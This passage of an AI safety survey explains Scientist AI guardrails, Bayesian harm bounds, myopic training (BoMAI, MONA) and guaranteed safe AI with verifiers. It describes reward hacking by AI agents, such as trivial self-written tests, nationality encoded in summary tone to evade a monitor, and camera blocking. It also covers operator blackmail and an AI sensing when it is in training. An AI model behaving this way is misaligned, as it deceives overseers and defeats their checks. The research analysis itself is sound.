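where P₀ is a prior that favours theories with short descriptions, and Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records. Training minimises a loss, J(Q), which is zero only when Q agrees with Pₙ on every query. Nobody can compute Pₙ exactly, so Q can only approximate it. The posterior can also be wrong if the data are poor. Bengio and colleagues call it honest in the narrower sense that its answers do not depend on what they would bring about.

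The Scientist AI argument also requires consequence-invariance, which means that the loss, the rule for updating the network, and the choice between saved versions must not depend on the consequences of releasing a predictor's answers. The predictor can still forecast those consequences. For example, training can penalise it for misjudging the chance that a bank will fail, but cannot reward it for saving the bank. If several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, separate code that people can audit picks one.

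The formal definition swaps futures that the prior considers equally likely and requires training to treat a predictor and its swapped version alike. In a simple example, a marker on a number line moves one step left or right each turn, partly in response to a published forecast. A predictor that satisfies this symmetry cannot steer the marker to +5 from both sides, because its mirror image would steer it to −5. But it can steer the marker to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The symmetry therefore rules out only some goals. It is a requirement on training, so a finished predictor may still violate it through errors.

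### The guardrail and the theorem

Before releasing an answer, the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability p of a harmful event H, both if the answer is released and if no answer is. It withholds the answer if the log-odds of H, ln(p / (1 − p)), are at least α higher with the answer than without one. People choose both H and α. With α = 0.5, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raised the probability of H from 1 to 2 per cent, because the log-odds would rise by about 0.70.

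The same predictor answers a question and estimates how dangerous that answer is, so a predictor with a hidden goal could rate its own harmful answers as safe. The theorem bounds the probability that training produces such a predictor.

A predictor is dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of H, as judged by Pₙ, by more than a chosen limit compared with never answering. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. Let C be a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within any band. Then at every step of training,

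probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof is short. Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most C × R, and the overall probability is a weighted average of those shares.

### Testing the assumptions

The bound is useful only if both C and R are small, and nobody can compute either directly. The full safety argument makes five main assumptions:

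- Dangerous predictors are rare in every loss band.
- Training does not greatly increase their share.
- Training is consequence-invariant.
- Nobody has arranged the prior or the data so that the posterior itself leads to harm.
- The guardrail would be good enough if the predictor matched the posterior exactly.

Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1 per cent of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000). They stress that the theorem does not assume independence, but without it the share can be much larger. If 1 per cent of predictors share the mistaken belief that flattering a patient is harmless, that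 one belief could cause all 10,000 errors, and R would then be at least 1 per cent. These predictors would meet the definition of dangerous without having a hidden goal.

Untrained predictors cause another problem. If a predictor starts out answering about 50 per cent to everything, it predicts the same chance of harm whether or not the guardrail releases an answer, so the predicted rise is close to zero and the guardrail releases everything. This is probably harmless when the only answer is "50 per cent". But if the same rule screens a harmful chatbot's messages, it approves them all, and R could be close to 1. Limiting the probability of harm itself, instead of its rise, would avoid this.

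The assumption about training is formally weak, because it requires only that some finite C exists. If R is 10^(−20,000), a C of 10^(19,000) still gives a tiny bound, but a C of 10^(20,000) makes the bound worthless. Training routinely finds networks that nobody would find by random choice, so C could be huge. Comparing predictors with similar losses removes the most obvious reason for a huge C, since training cannot favour the dangerous ones for being more accurate, but it could still favour them by accident. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether quantities that guide training, such as gradients, predict which networks are dangerous, but they report no such test.

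Engineers can partly check consequence-invariance by searching the training code for forbidden rewards. The formal symmetry is much harder to certify from a predictor's behaviour, and exactly how it relates to the ban on those rewards is an open question. Selection can also happen outside the code. If customers abandon a predictor because they dislike its answers, and its developer changes the training recipe to win them back, the consequences of those answers have influenced the next predictor. Gwern made a similar argument about Google Maps.

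The argument assumes that nobody has deliberately manipulated the prior or the data. Contextualisation helps against manipulated data, because a false web page counts only as evidence that somebody wrote it, but this protection fails if an attacker corrupts the contextualisation step.

Even a perfect predictor may not make the guardrail adequate, because small risks can add up. Suppose 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and these increases add up to 10. That would raise the disaster's probability from one in a million to about 2 per cent, even though each answer stays well under a limit of 0.5. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave designing a risk budget for a whole series of answers to future work.

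The argument also has a fallback version for readers who reject the claims about C and R. If the predictor approaches the posterior with enough computation, and the guardrail is adequate for the posterior, the guarded system becomes safe in the limit. Developers cannot use this result to determine when they have trained a predictor for long enough. Neither version covers deliberate misuse, harm from uncoordinated honest mistakes, or interactions among several predictors.

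### A cautious bound on harm

A guardrail can match the Bayesian posterior and still underestimate a danger, because the posterior averages over theories and may give the true one little weight. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the harm estimate from the most pessimistic theory that remains plausible. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, this estimate is at least as high as the true theory's.

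Suppose three theories about the pump's sensor give different chances that a particular order will push the pressure past the limit:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor is accurate | 70% | 0.1% |
| It reads slightly low | 25% | 2% |
| It reads very low | 5% | 60% |

The average chance of harm is about 3.6 per cent, so a guardrail with a limit of 5 per cent allows the order. If the sensor actually reads very low, the guardrail has allowed a 60 per cent chance of harm.

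The cautious method ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction β of the combined probability of that theory and those ranked above it. With β = 0.1, it drops the "very low" theory and gives a bound of 2 per cent. With β = 0.04, it keeps all three theories and gives a bound of 60 per cent, which blocks the order.

If the true theory had prior probability p, then with probability at least 1 − β/p, the true chance of harm never exceeds the bound. This result holds even if the data change as the system acts. If all three theories started with equal probability, the guarantee holds with probability at least 70 per cent for β = 0.1 and at least 88 per cent for β = 0.04. Reaching 99 per cent requires a β of about 0.003.

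Requiring greater confidence therefore allows less plausible theories to block actions. If a million theories start out equally likely, a 99 per cent guarantee needs β = 10^(−8), so a theory with a posterior probability of one in a hundred million can block an action. Some of these theories may fit all the data and still wrongly predict that a useful action is harmful. Bengio and colleagues give no limit on how much useful activity this would prevent.

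When the data are independent samples from one fixed source, they prove a simpler result. After enough observations, it is enough to use the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and chance of harm. In the pump example this is again the "very low" theory, since 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. However, the theorem does not specify how many observations are needed. All these results require the true theory to be among the candidates.

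### What exists so far

Bengio and colleagues tested the cautious bound in a game played on a machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten known yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features increase the reward. A reward above a certain level makes the machine explode and ends the game, so the most rewarding levers are also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 pulls for each guardrail.

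With β close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions but little reward. With β close to 1, it rejected few levers and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the posterior average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so even a 90 per cent guarantee requires β to be below about 0.0001. The game therefore gives little evidence that a guardrail can provide a useful guarantee and still allow useful activity.

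Explosions were also common when a guardrail knew the true theory but allowed a 10 per cent risk per pull. Over 25 pulls at that risk, the chance of an explosion is 93 per cent. Small risks could add up in the same way over a series of answers from the Scientist AI.

Nobody has yet reported a test of the full Scientist AI design. The 2026 safety argument contains no experiments, and it lists requirements for contextualisation without giving an algorithm. It also specifies that the predictor should not start from an existing language model, so LawZero would have to pay for large-scale training from scratch. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale.

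In an experiment that LawZero lists among its research, existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activations, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances, dropout, is common in training, so a model might use it to recognise that it is in training. This matters for any safety argument based on behaviour during training, but the experiment does not test the Scientist AI.

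### Can prediction be separated from agency?

Accurate prediction may require goal-directed search. To judge whether a conjecture is true, for example, a predictor may need to search for a proof. Yudkowsky made a similar point about planners in his reply to Karnofsky. Bengio and colleagues answer that a search need not aim at changing the world. The Explainer searches for explanations that fit a fixed dataset, and separate code can run calculations or look things up to answer a question more accurately.

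This distinction between kinds of reward is sound, but training for accuracy might still create a process inside the network that pursues some other goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would have to coordinate its errors across many queries while keeping its loss low. This reply depends on the sizes of C and R, so it is no stronger than the case for those two assumptions.

They also expect the Explainer's written reasons to expose many hidden goals. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that people could trust the system when it expresses high confidence, although it might withhold knowledge. The 2026 safety argument is more cautious. It acknowledges that the network may have knowledge it cannot put into words, and its overconfidence result shows only that confident errors become rare with enough training.

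A predictor that never learns by acting might also be less capable than an agent. Gwern's argument about the sticking valve seems to support this, because choosing the tests reduces their number from thousands to 12. But a predictor can help choose those tests. At each step, it estimates the chance that the valve sticks at each reading, and a short program or a person tests the reading whose chance is closest to 50 per cent. This also takes 12 tests. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that probabilistic predictions can guide experiments without reinforcement learning. Whether this works as well for long programming tasks or original research is unknown.

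The predictor and program together form an agent, and the same method works for harmful goals. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could repeatedly ask the predictor what to do next to build a weapon, carry out the answer and feed back the result. The predictor's lack of goals does not protect against this, so they rely on guardrails, security and law. The goal would be visible in the surrounding code or the user's questions, which makes it easier to audit than one hidden in a network's weights.

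LawZero is now working on its own agentic extensions, according to its statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), but the theorem does not cover them. The statement also denies any trade-off between accuracy and safety. That is plausible for the predictor alone, since its loss penalises both honest errors and deceptive answers. But the lever game showed a trade-off between safety and usefulness for an agent behind a guardrail, because the most cautious guardrails blocked nearly everything the agent could do.

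## Myopic agents: limiting how far ahead a system optimises

The Scientist AI's training gives no reward for the effects of its answers. A myopic agent may act in the world and earn rewards for what it does, but its training counts only immediate or near-term rewards. Its designers hope this will keep it from ever learning harmful plans whose rewards come later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to choose, in each state sᵢ, the action a that maximises

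r(sᵢ, a) + 𝔼[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …],

where r is the reward, 𝔼 is the average over what may happen next, and the sum runs to the end of the task. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Fully myopic training keeps only the first term, r(sᵢ, a), which is the same as setting γ to 0.

Suppose the pump's controller earns 1 point in each normal cycle. It could instead spend one cycle jamming the pressure sensor at a low reading, which earns nothing, and then pump twice as much and earn 2 points in every later cycle. Over ten cycles, with γ = 1, normal pumping earns 10 points and jamming earns 18, so ordinary training favours jamming. Myopic training counts only the current cycle, in which jamming earns 0 points and normal pumping earns 1, so it favours normal pumping. But servicing the pump may also earn nothing for one cycle and 2 points in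 every later cycle, and myopic training would then discourage servicing too.

### Training, policy and representation

"Myopic" can describe a training objective, the policy that training produces, or a system that cannot represent the future. Developers choose the objective and can read it in the training code. A policy is myopic if it ignores later effects when choosing actions, which is as hard to confirm in a large network as the absence of goals. A myopic objective can produce a policy that works over longer periods. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) gives the example of language models, which are trained to predict only the next piece of text and yet write coherent paragraphs.

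A system that cannot represent the future cannot plan. The pump's lookup table is such a system, since it only matches readings to orders. But if ordinary training fills in the table, one entry may still be "jam the sensor", because the training procedure selected entries for their later effects. Removing foresight from the finished system therefore does not help if its training optimised for long-term results.

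### An agent sealed in a room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a myopic objective with physical isolation. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, BoMAI prints a text of limited length on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and all its remaining steps get a reward of 0.

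BoMAI maximises reward for the current episode only. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode is over, when that episode's rewards are already fixed. Gaining power over the outside world therefore cannot increase its reward, even if it can compute exactly how to do so. The counterfactual oracle removes the same incentive by earning reward only for answers that nobody reads. BoMAI gets much more feedback because its operator reads and scores every answer.

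But the agent acts on a learned world model, which may be wrong. The computer stores each reward in a memory cell, and the agent might model its reward as the number in that cell instead of the operator's judgement. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the cell. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both models fit all the past data. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same design, raises this problem again.

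Cohen and colleagues favour the harmless model by penalising memory use. Each world model's prior probability includes a factor β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the number of memory cells the model may use during an episode. Between episodes, its memory is unlimited. A model can therefore save memory by treating the outside world as frozen while the door is shut and updating it afterwards. An agent that plans with such a model has nothing to gain from changing the outside world. This comes close to a system that cannot represent later effects, although the penalty makes other models less likely rather than excluding them.

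#### The theorem and its assumptions

A world model is "benign" if its rewards never depend on outside events that the same episode's actions caused. The safety theorem is

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode on, BoMAI always plans with a benign model) = 1.

In other words, designers can bring this probability as close to 1 as they like by making the memory penalty severe enough. The proof makes three assumptions:

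- The true environment is among the world models the agent considers.
- Every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions. This is more likely when the agent expects to learn more from it, but the probability of such episodes falls towards zero. Another theorem shows that if the agent's list of possible mentor policies includes the real one, any shortfall in BoMAI's expected reward per episode relative to the mentor's also shrinks towards zero. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to become vastly superhuman, but they do not prove this.

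Neither theorem gives an upper limit on how many episodes this takes. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would quickly learn that opening the door ends its reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. A severe memory penalty may slow learning, because it lowers the true model's starting probability relative to models that use less memory.

The BoMAI paper supports its memory assumption by observing that, among the better agents on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. This fits the assumption but is far from a test of it. BoMAI would also have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, so nobody could run it.

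BoMAI is limited to tasks an operator can judge inside the room, such as constructing an argument, solving a written problem or proposing a research agenda. With enough medical data, BoMAI might propose a cancer treatment, but the reward could not depend on a clinical trial, because the trial would happen after the episode. BoMAI therefore has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues suggest using a later episode to ask for the best argument against a proposal, so that operators become better judges over time.

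They also consider blackmail, in which the agent threatens to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. The operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing once outside, since the agent has no other way to act there. But the theorem concerns only the agent's motives, so an honest answer can still do harm when the operator leaves and acts on it, as with the calculator and the pump.

### Approval-directed agents

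An overseer can supply the foresight that a myopic agent lacks. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this in 2014 and called such systems approval-directed agents. The agent estimates how highly the overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. *Abstract approval-direction* describes the agent as maximising how good the operator would consider the action "upon reflection", and contrasts this with maximising a utility function.

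In chess, an approval-directed agent plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected the agent's mistakes to be less serious. If a bored overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent behaves carelessly and people soon notice, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error.

### MONA

MONA, or Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a training method that Farquhar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind from similar ideas. It trains the policy to choose, in each state, the action that maximises

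rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. For the pump, an overseer might add 5 points for servicing and nothing for jamming the sensor. Servicing then scores 5, normal pumping 1 and jamming 0. The overseer does not have to recognise jamming as an attack, as long as they see no use in it.

The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want. A hack is multi-step if it needs at least two steps to work, such as jamming the sensor and then overfilling the pipe.

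Farquhar and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 describes the agent's control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. In a diagram of causes and effects, it has one exactly when a chain of arrows leads from its action, through the quantity, to a reward that counts in training. Under ordinary training, the action aᵢ affects the state sᵢ, which affects sᵢ₊₁ and so on, and all the later rewards count, so the agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from step i onwards. Under MONA, only the two rewards for step i count, so the agent has control incentives on sᵢ, rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ, but not on later states or rewards.

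The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action. The theorem also does not guarantee how a trained agent will behave. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a myopic agent can start a hack by accident, even with perfect optimisation. If jamming the sensor happened to earn 2 points immediately, a myopic controller would jam it and could then overfill the pipe in later cycles.

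### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Two of them had two steps each and used an agent based on the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In those two, both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed credit for the second step back to the first.

In the first setting, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to solve it. The agent earned more reward the more tests its program passed. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was hacking the reward. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function.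 The ordinary agent earned more reward in training, but the MONA agent did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They think this affected its learning in subtle ways.

In the second setting, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it with access only to the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality (accept if Welsh, reject if English) but matched their finances only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

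The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the ordinary agent scored higher. The ordinary agent's summaries never mentioned nationality, but they described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

The monitor did not cause this hidden code. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid the information in the tone of its summaries. They think the original model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, and that this tendency shaped what the agent learned.

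The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a four-by-four grid. The designers want the agent to push one of two boxes into a hole, which earns 1 point. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both boxes in and earn 2 points. With a one-step horizon and perfect approval, the agent behaved as intended, while agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

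The researchers also applied MONA to an agent that already blocked the camera every time, and training removed the habit. MONA had therefore changed what training rewarded, not merely kept the agent from discovering the trick. However, the researchers calculated the perfect approval from a policy that already solved the game as intended, which a real overseer would rarely have.

### When approval depends on outcomes

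Simulating what happens after an action and scoring the result is an obvious way to improve approval, but in the pump example it would teach the agent to jam the sensor. If the overseer ran the remaining nine cycles in a simulator and counted the points, jamming the sensor would get an approval of 18.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan setting. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of a model, which decided on the loan, and used the score of that decision as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the tone, and the fixed model responded to the tone without being trained to. Myopic optimisation removed the agent's incentive to coordinate with its own later steps, but not its incentive to influence another model.

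In the safest form of approval on the list, the overseer judges only whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. In a less restrictive form, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next. An overseer could also use a prediction market, in which traders bet on the result. But traders who noticed the hidden code in a loan summary could correctly bet on a high reward without telling anyone why. At the far end of the list, the overseer waits for the real outcome and calculates approval from it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

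#### A learned overseer

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. Two small classifiers estimated how likely an action was to lead to intended behaviour and to hacking, and the difference between the estimates served as the approval score.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
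| MONA, best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the MONA team had released, so they are not an independent replication. The last row comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. The agent mostly failed to push a box into the hole, so it had little chance to block the camera first. Heath acknowledges this, and also that most settings had only one run. The result therefore does not establish that learned approval is safe, or that it must be this much less capable.

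### Ngo's case against myopic training

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training has no clear safety benefit and makes supervision much harder, because somebody must judge each action before its results are known. If an agent sends an email, ordinary training can give no reward at first and wait for the reply, but a myopic overseer has to decide immediately whether sending it was a good idea. Similarly, AlphaGo's developers needed only a rule for who had won, whereas a myopic version would have needed someone who understood the value of each move.

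Ngo's argument against the benefit begins with an equivalence. Let M(s, a) be any approval function, and define a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Under this reward, M(s, a) is exactly the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a and then acts as well as possible. An ordinary agent trained on R and a myopic agent trained on M therefore have the same best policy, and both may need to reason about the distant future to find it. Myopic training alone does not make the agent think myopically.

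Ngo also doubted that myopia prevents manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and its plan for the book includes propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer must predict the rest of the book, and may be influenced by the predicted propaganda. An overseer whose predictions are too vague to influence it may also be unable to train a useful agent. For example, the overseer has to predict a rocket's design in detail to approve the right bolt months before anyone needs it.

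Rohin Shah, later senior author on *MONA*, accepted that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking and that judging actions in advance is a serious handicap. But he replied that small errors in a reward can make a catastrophic policy the best one, which small errors in approval usually do not do. An agent rewarded for collecting berries may benefit from taking over the world to get more, but an overseer who sees it start to do so will disapprove. Ngo answered that an overseer who notices this could also penalise it through an ordinary reward. Their disagreement is therefore largely about whether people judge single steps more reliably than outcomes.

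The later experiments support each of them on a different point. Ngo's equivalence depends on a specially constructed reward R, whereas developers normally start with a reward such as "tests passed". With the same rewards, the two methods produced very different behaviour, so the choice of horizon matters in practice. But the loan experiment with simulated outcomes supports Ngo's warning that hacking can return when the overseer takes over tracing consequences.

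### Hacks and goals that myopia does not prevent

MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. A chatbot that flatters its user gets the user's approval immediately. In the programming experiment, the agent could also have written a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. They admit that this may be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman systems, which might do unacceptable damage in a single step.

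An agent can also acquire goals from sources other than its rewards. For example, developers may give a language model a "character", which Farquhar and colleagues warn might pursue hacks that training never encouraged. MONA removes one reason an agent might learn such behaviour, but it cannot rule out others.

Even an agent that cares only about the present episode may act to benefit other episodes. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent with two buttons. "STOP" ends the environment and gives the agent 1 point, while "DEFERENCE" takes 1 point from it and gives the previous episode's agent 10. STOP is better if the agent considers only its own button press. But if it assumes that its successor will make the same choice, it expects 10 − 1 = 9 points from DEFERENCE. Similarly, an agent that cannot tell whether it is in training or in use might deceive its overseers because the expected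 benefit outweighs the loss. A myopic reward therefore leads to myopic behaviour only if the agent also treats its decision as separate from those of similar agents.

### Move 37

In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players took for a blunder but recognised as brilliant after the game. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because no overseer would have approved it in advance.

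A MONA agent can still do more than copy its overseer. Suppose the approval for each action equals the reward an expert could expect to earn after it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the expert's in every state, because at each step the agent can choose a better action than the expert would. If the expert's policy is perfect, so is the agent's. But these guarantees concern only the original reward. If that reward has a loophole, as in Camera Dropbox, the perfect policy exploits it, and approval based on that policy teaches the agent to do the same.

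Developers have no reason to use MONA for Go, where the rules define winning exactly and a strange move that wins is a good move. When the reward is imperfect, a strange move that scores well may be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose hacks people can no longer reliably detect, where it may be worth losing some good moves that nobody understands to avoid the harmful ones. The researchers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still detect and correct hacks before they did catastrophic harm.

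## Guaranteed safe AI: world model, specification and verifier

MONA depends on an overseer who can judge whether an action is a good idea. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of designs that replace this judgement with a proof about what the action will do. Dalrymple and colleagues set out the framework in 2024. It has three parts:

- a world model, which predicts how the AI's outputs will affect its surroundings
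- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which checks the AI or a single output against the other two and issues a certificate if it passes

The AI can be a neural network of any size, with unknown goals. A gatekeeper lets an output reach the world only if the output has a valid certificate. An oracle's designers limit the channel through which it can act, but a gatekeeper can let an AI control machinery directly, as long as each command has a certificate.

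Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to meet the standards of other safety-critical industries. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade. A certificate can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computation, so it does not have to promise zero risk. Ideally, the public would deliberate on how much risk to accept.

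### A command to a power grid

Suppose an AI plans the output of each power station on a small grid for every half-hour. Supply must stay close to demand, and automatic reserves can cover a shortfall of up to 250 megawatts (MW). The AI proposes switching off a 300 MW gas plant to save fuel. Demand is forecast to be 3,000 MW and wind power 800 MW, and the stations still running produce another 2,100 MW. This leaves an expected shortfall of 100 MW, which the reserves can cover.

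The gatekeeper deals with the proposal as follows.

1. The world model gives ranges instead of a forecast. Demand will be between 2,900 and 3,100 MW, and wind power between 600 and 900 MW.
2. The specification requires the shortfall to stay at or below 250 MW for the whole half-hour. It allows any surplus, because operators can turn wind turbines down.
3. The verifier calculates the worst case, 3,100 − (2,100 + 600) = 400 MW. It refuses a certificate and returns the counterexample of high demand with little wind.
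4. The AI now proposes lowering the gas plant's output by 150 MW. The worst case is 3,100 − (2,100 + 150 + 600) = 250 MW, so the verifier issues a certificate and the gatekeeper sends the command.
5. If the AI finds no acceptable command in time, a simple backup controller runs the gas plant at full power, which leaves a worst-case shortfall of 100 MW.

The first plan would have worked if the forecast had been right, so the guarantee requires burning some extra fuel. A more cautious world model requires burning even more. If the engineers lower the minimum for wind to 500 MW, the AI can reduce the gas plant's output by only 50 MW. At a minimum of 450 MW it cannot reduce the output at all, and below that even the backup controller fails the specification. Engineers therefore can't keep widening a world model's ranges to make it safer, because eventually no plan will pass the gatekeeper.

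### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part by how much safety each would provide if it worked, not by how feasible it is.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges assess safety | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, compared with human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
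| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logical rules, with neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the property must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI writes in parts and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
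| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | A combination of levels 5 and 6 |
| 8 | | | The same, with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. For formal proofs, Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient, because people can read the few hundred lines of a proof checker instead of the proof.

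A high level in one column does not make up for a low level in another. The grid's verifier is at level 10 because its proof is a single sum, while its specification and audited ranges are at about level 3. If the engineers replaced those ranges with a black-box simulator, the sum would be just as easy to check, but nobody would know whether its inputs were right.

### Where the framework gives up expressive power

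The framework restricts the languages used around the AI but leaves the AI's expressive power intact. The modelling language must be simple enough for people to audit and for the verifier to analyse. This is hardest when the model includes people, since an accurate simulation of a person would itself be a general AI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing things people might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. The grid's demand range does this, because it covers every combination of households switching on kettles that adds up to between 2,900 and 3,100 MW. The tradeoff is that the model can't predict which combination will occur.

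Specifications can express some conditions that ordinary reward functions usually cannot, such as the order of events. But they must not contain unlimited goals, such as "make electricity as cheap as possible". It must be possible to satisfy a specification completely, so that the AI has no reason to keep optimising.

The third restriction limits which actions the gatekeeper allows. An AI with hidden goals could still choose among the certified actions to send a message or steer events. Defenders of the framework propose also requiring a proof that the answer is the only one that meets the requirements. For example, the grid's specification could ask for the largest safe reduction in gas, which is exactly 150 MW. The AI can then only give that answer or none, so its choice carries at most one bit. This is a stricter version of the low-bandwidth oracle's list, and it works only for problems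 with a single best answer.

Blocking unsafe actions may also leave a task unfinished or in an unsafe state. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies on verifying the plans of agents built on language models, highlights a test with agents that carried out transactions. Blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's old booking before the gatekeeper blocks the new one. The grid avoids this problem because its backup controller is safe at every step, but many tasks have no such fallback.

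### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI). Both later co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, which makes a weaker claim. Their 2023 argument has five premises.

1. If a system has no proof of safety, hostile AGIs will very probably find a weakness and exploit it.
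2. No AGI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible.
3. Checking a proof is fast and needs little code, so people can trust the result without trusting the AGI that wrote the proof.
4. People can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define which actions are safe.
5. AI will soon be able to write the programs and proofs on the scale required.

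Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that powerful hardware should run only programs that carry a proof of compliance with agreed standards, and that this rule should apply worldwide. Laboratories, drones and chip factories would also require proofs before acting. In their example, terrorists try to use an AGI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones, but they would fail at every stage because they lacked the required proof. They expect that most programs in use would not be neural networks, whose inner workings seem too messy to verify. AI would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would rewrite them as ordinary code.

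The third premise is well supported, and the fifth has become much more plausible since 2023 because AI systems have written proofs about existing software. The second is true of mathematics, but "provably impossible" means impossible in a model. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. They propose extending the proofs to the physical components, which again depends on the fourth premise.

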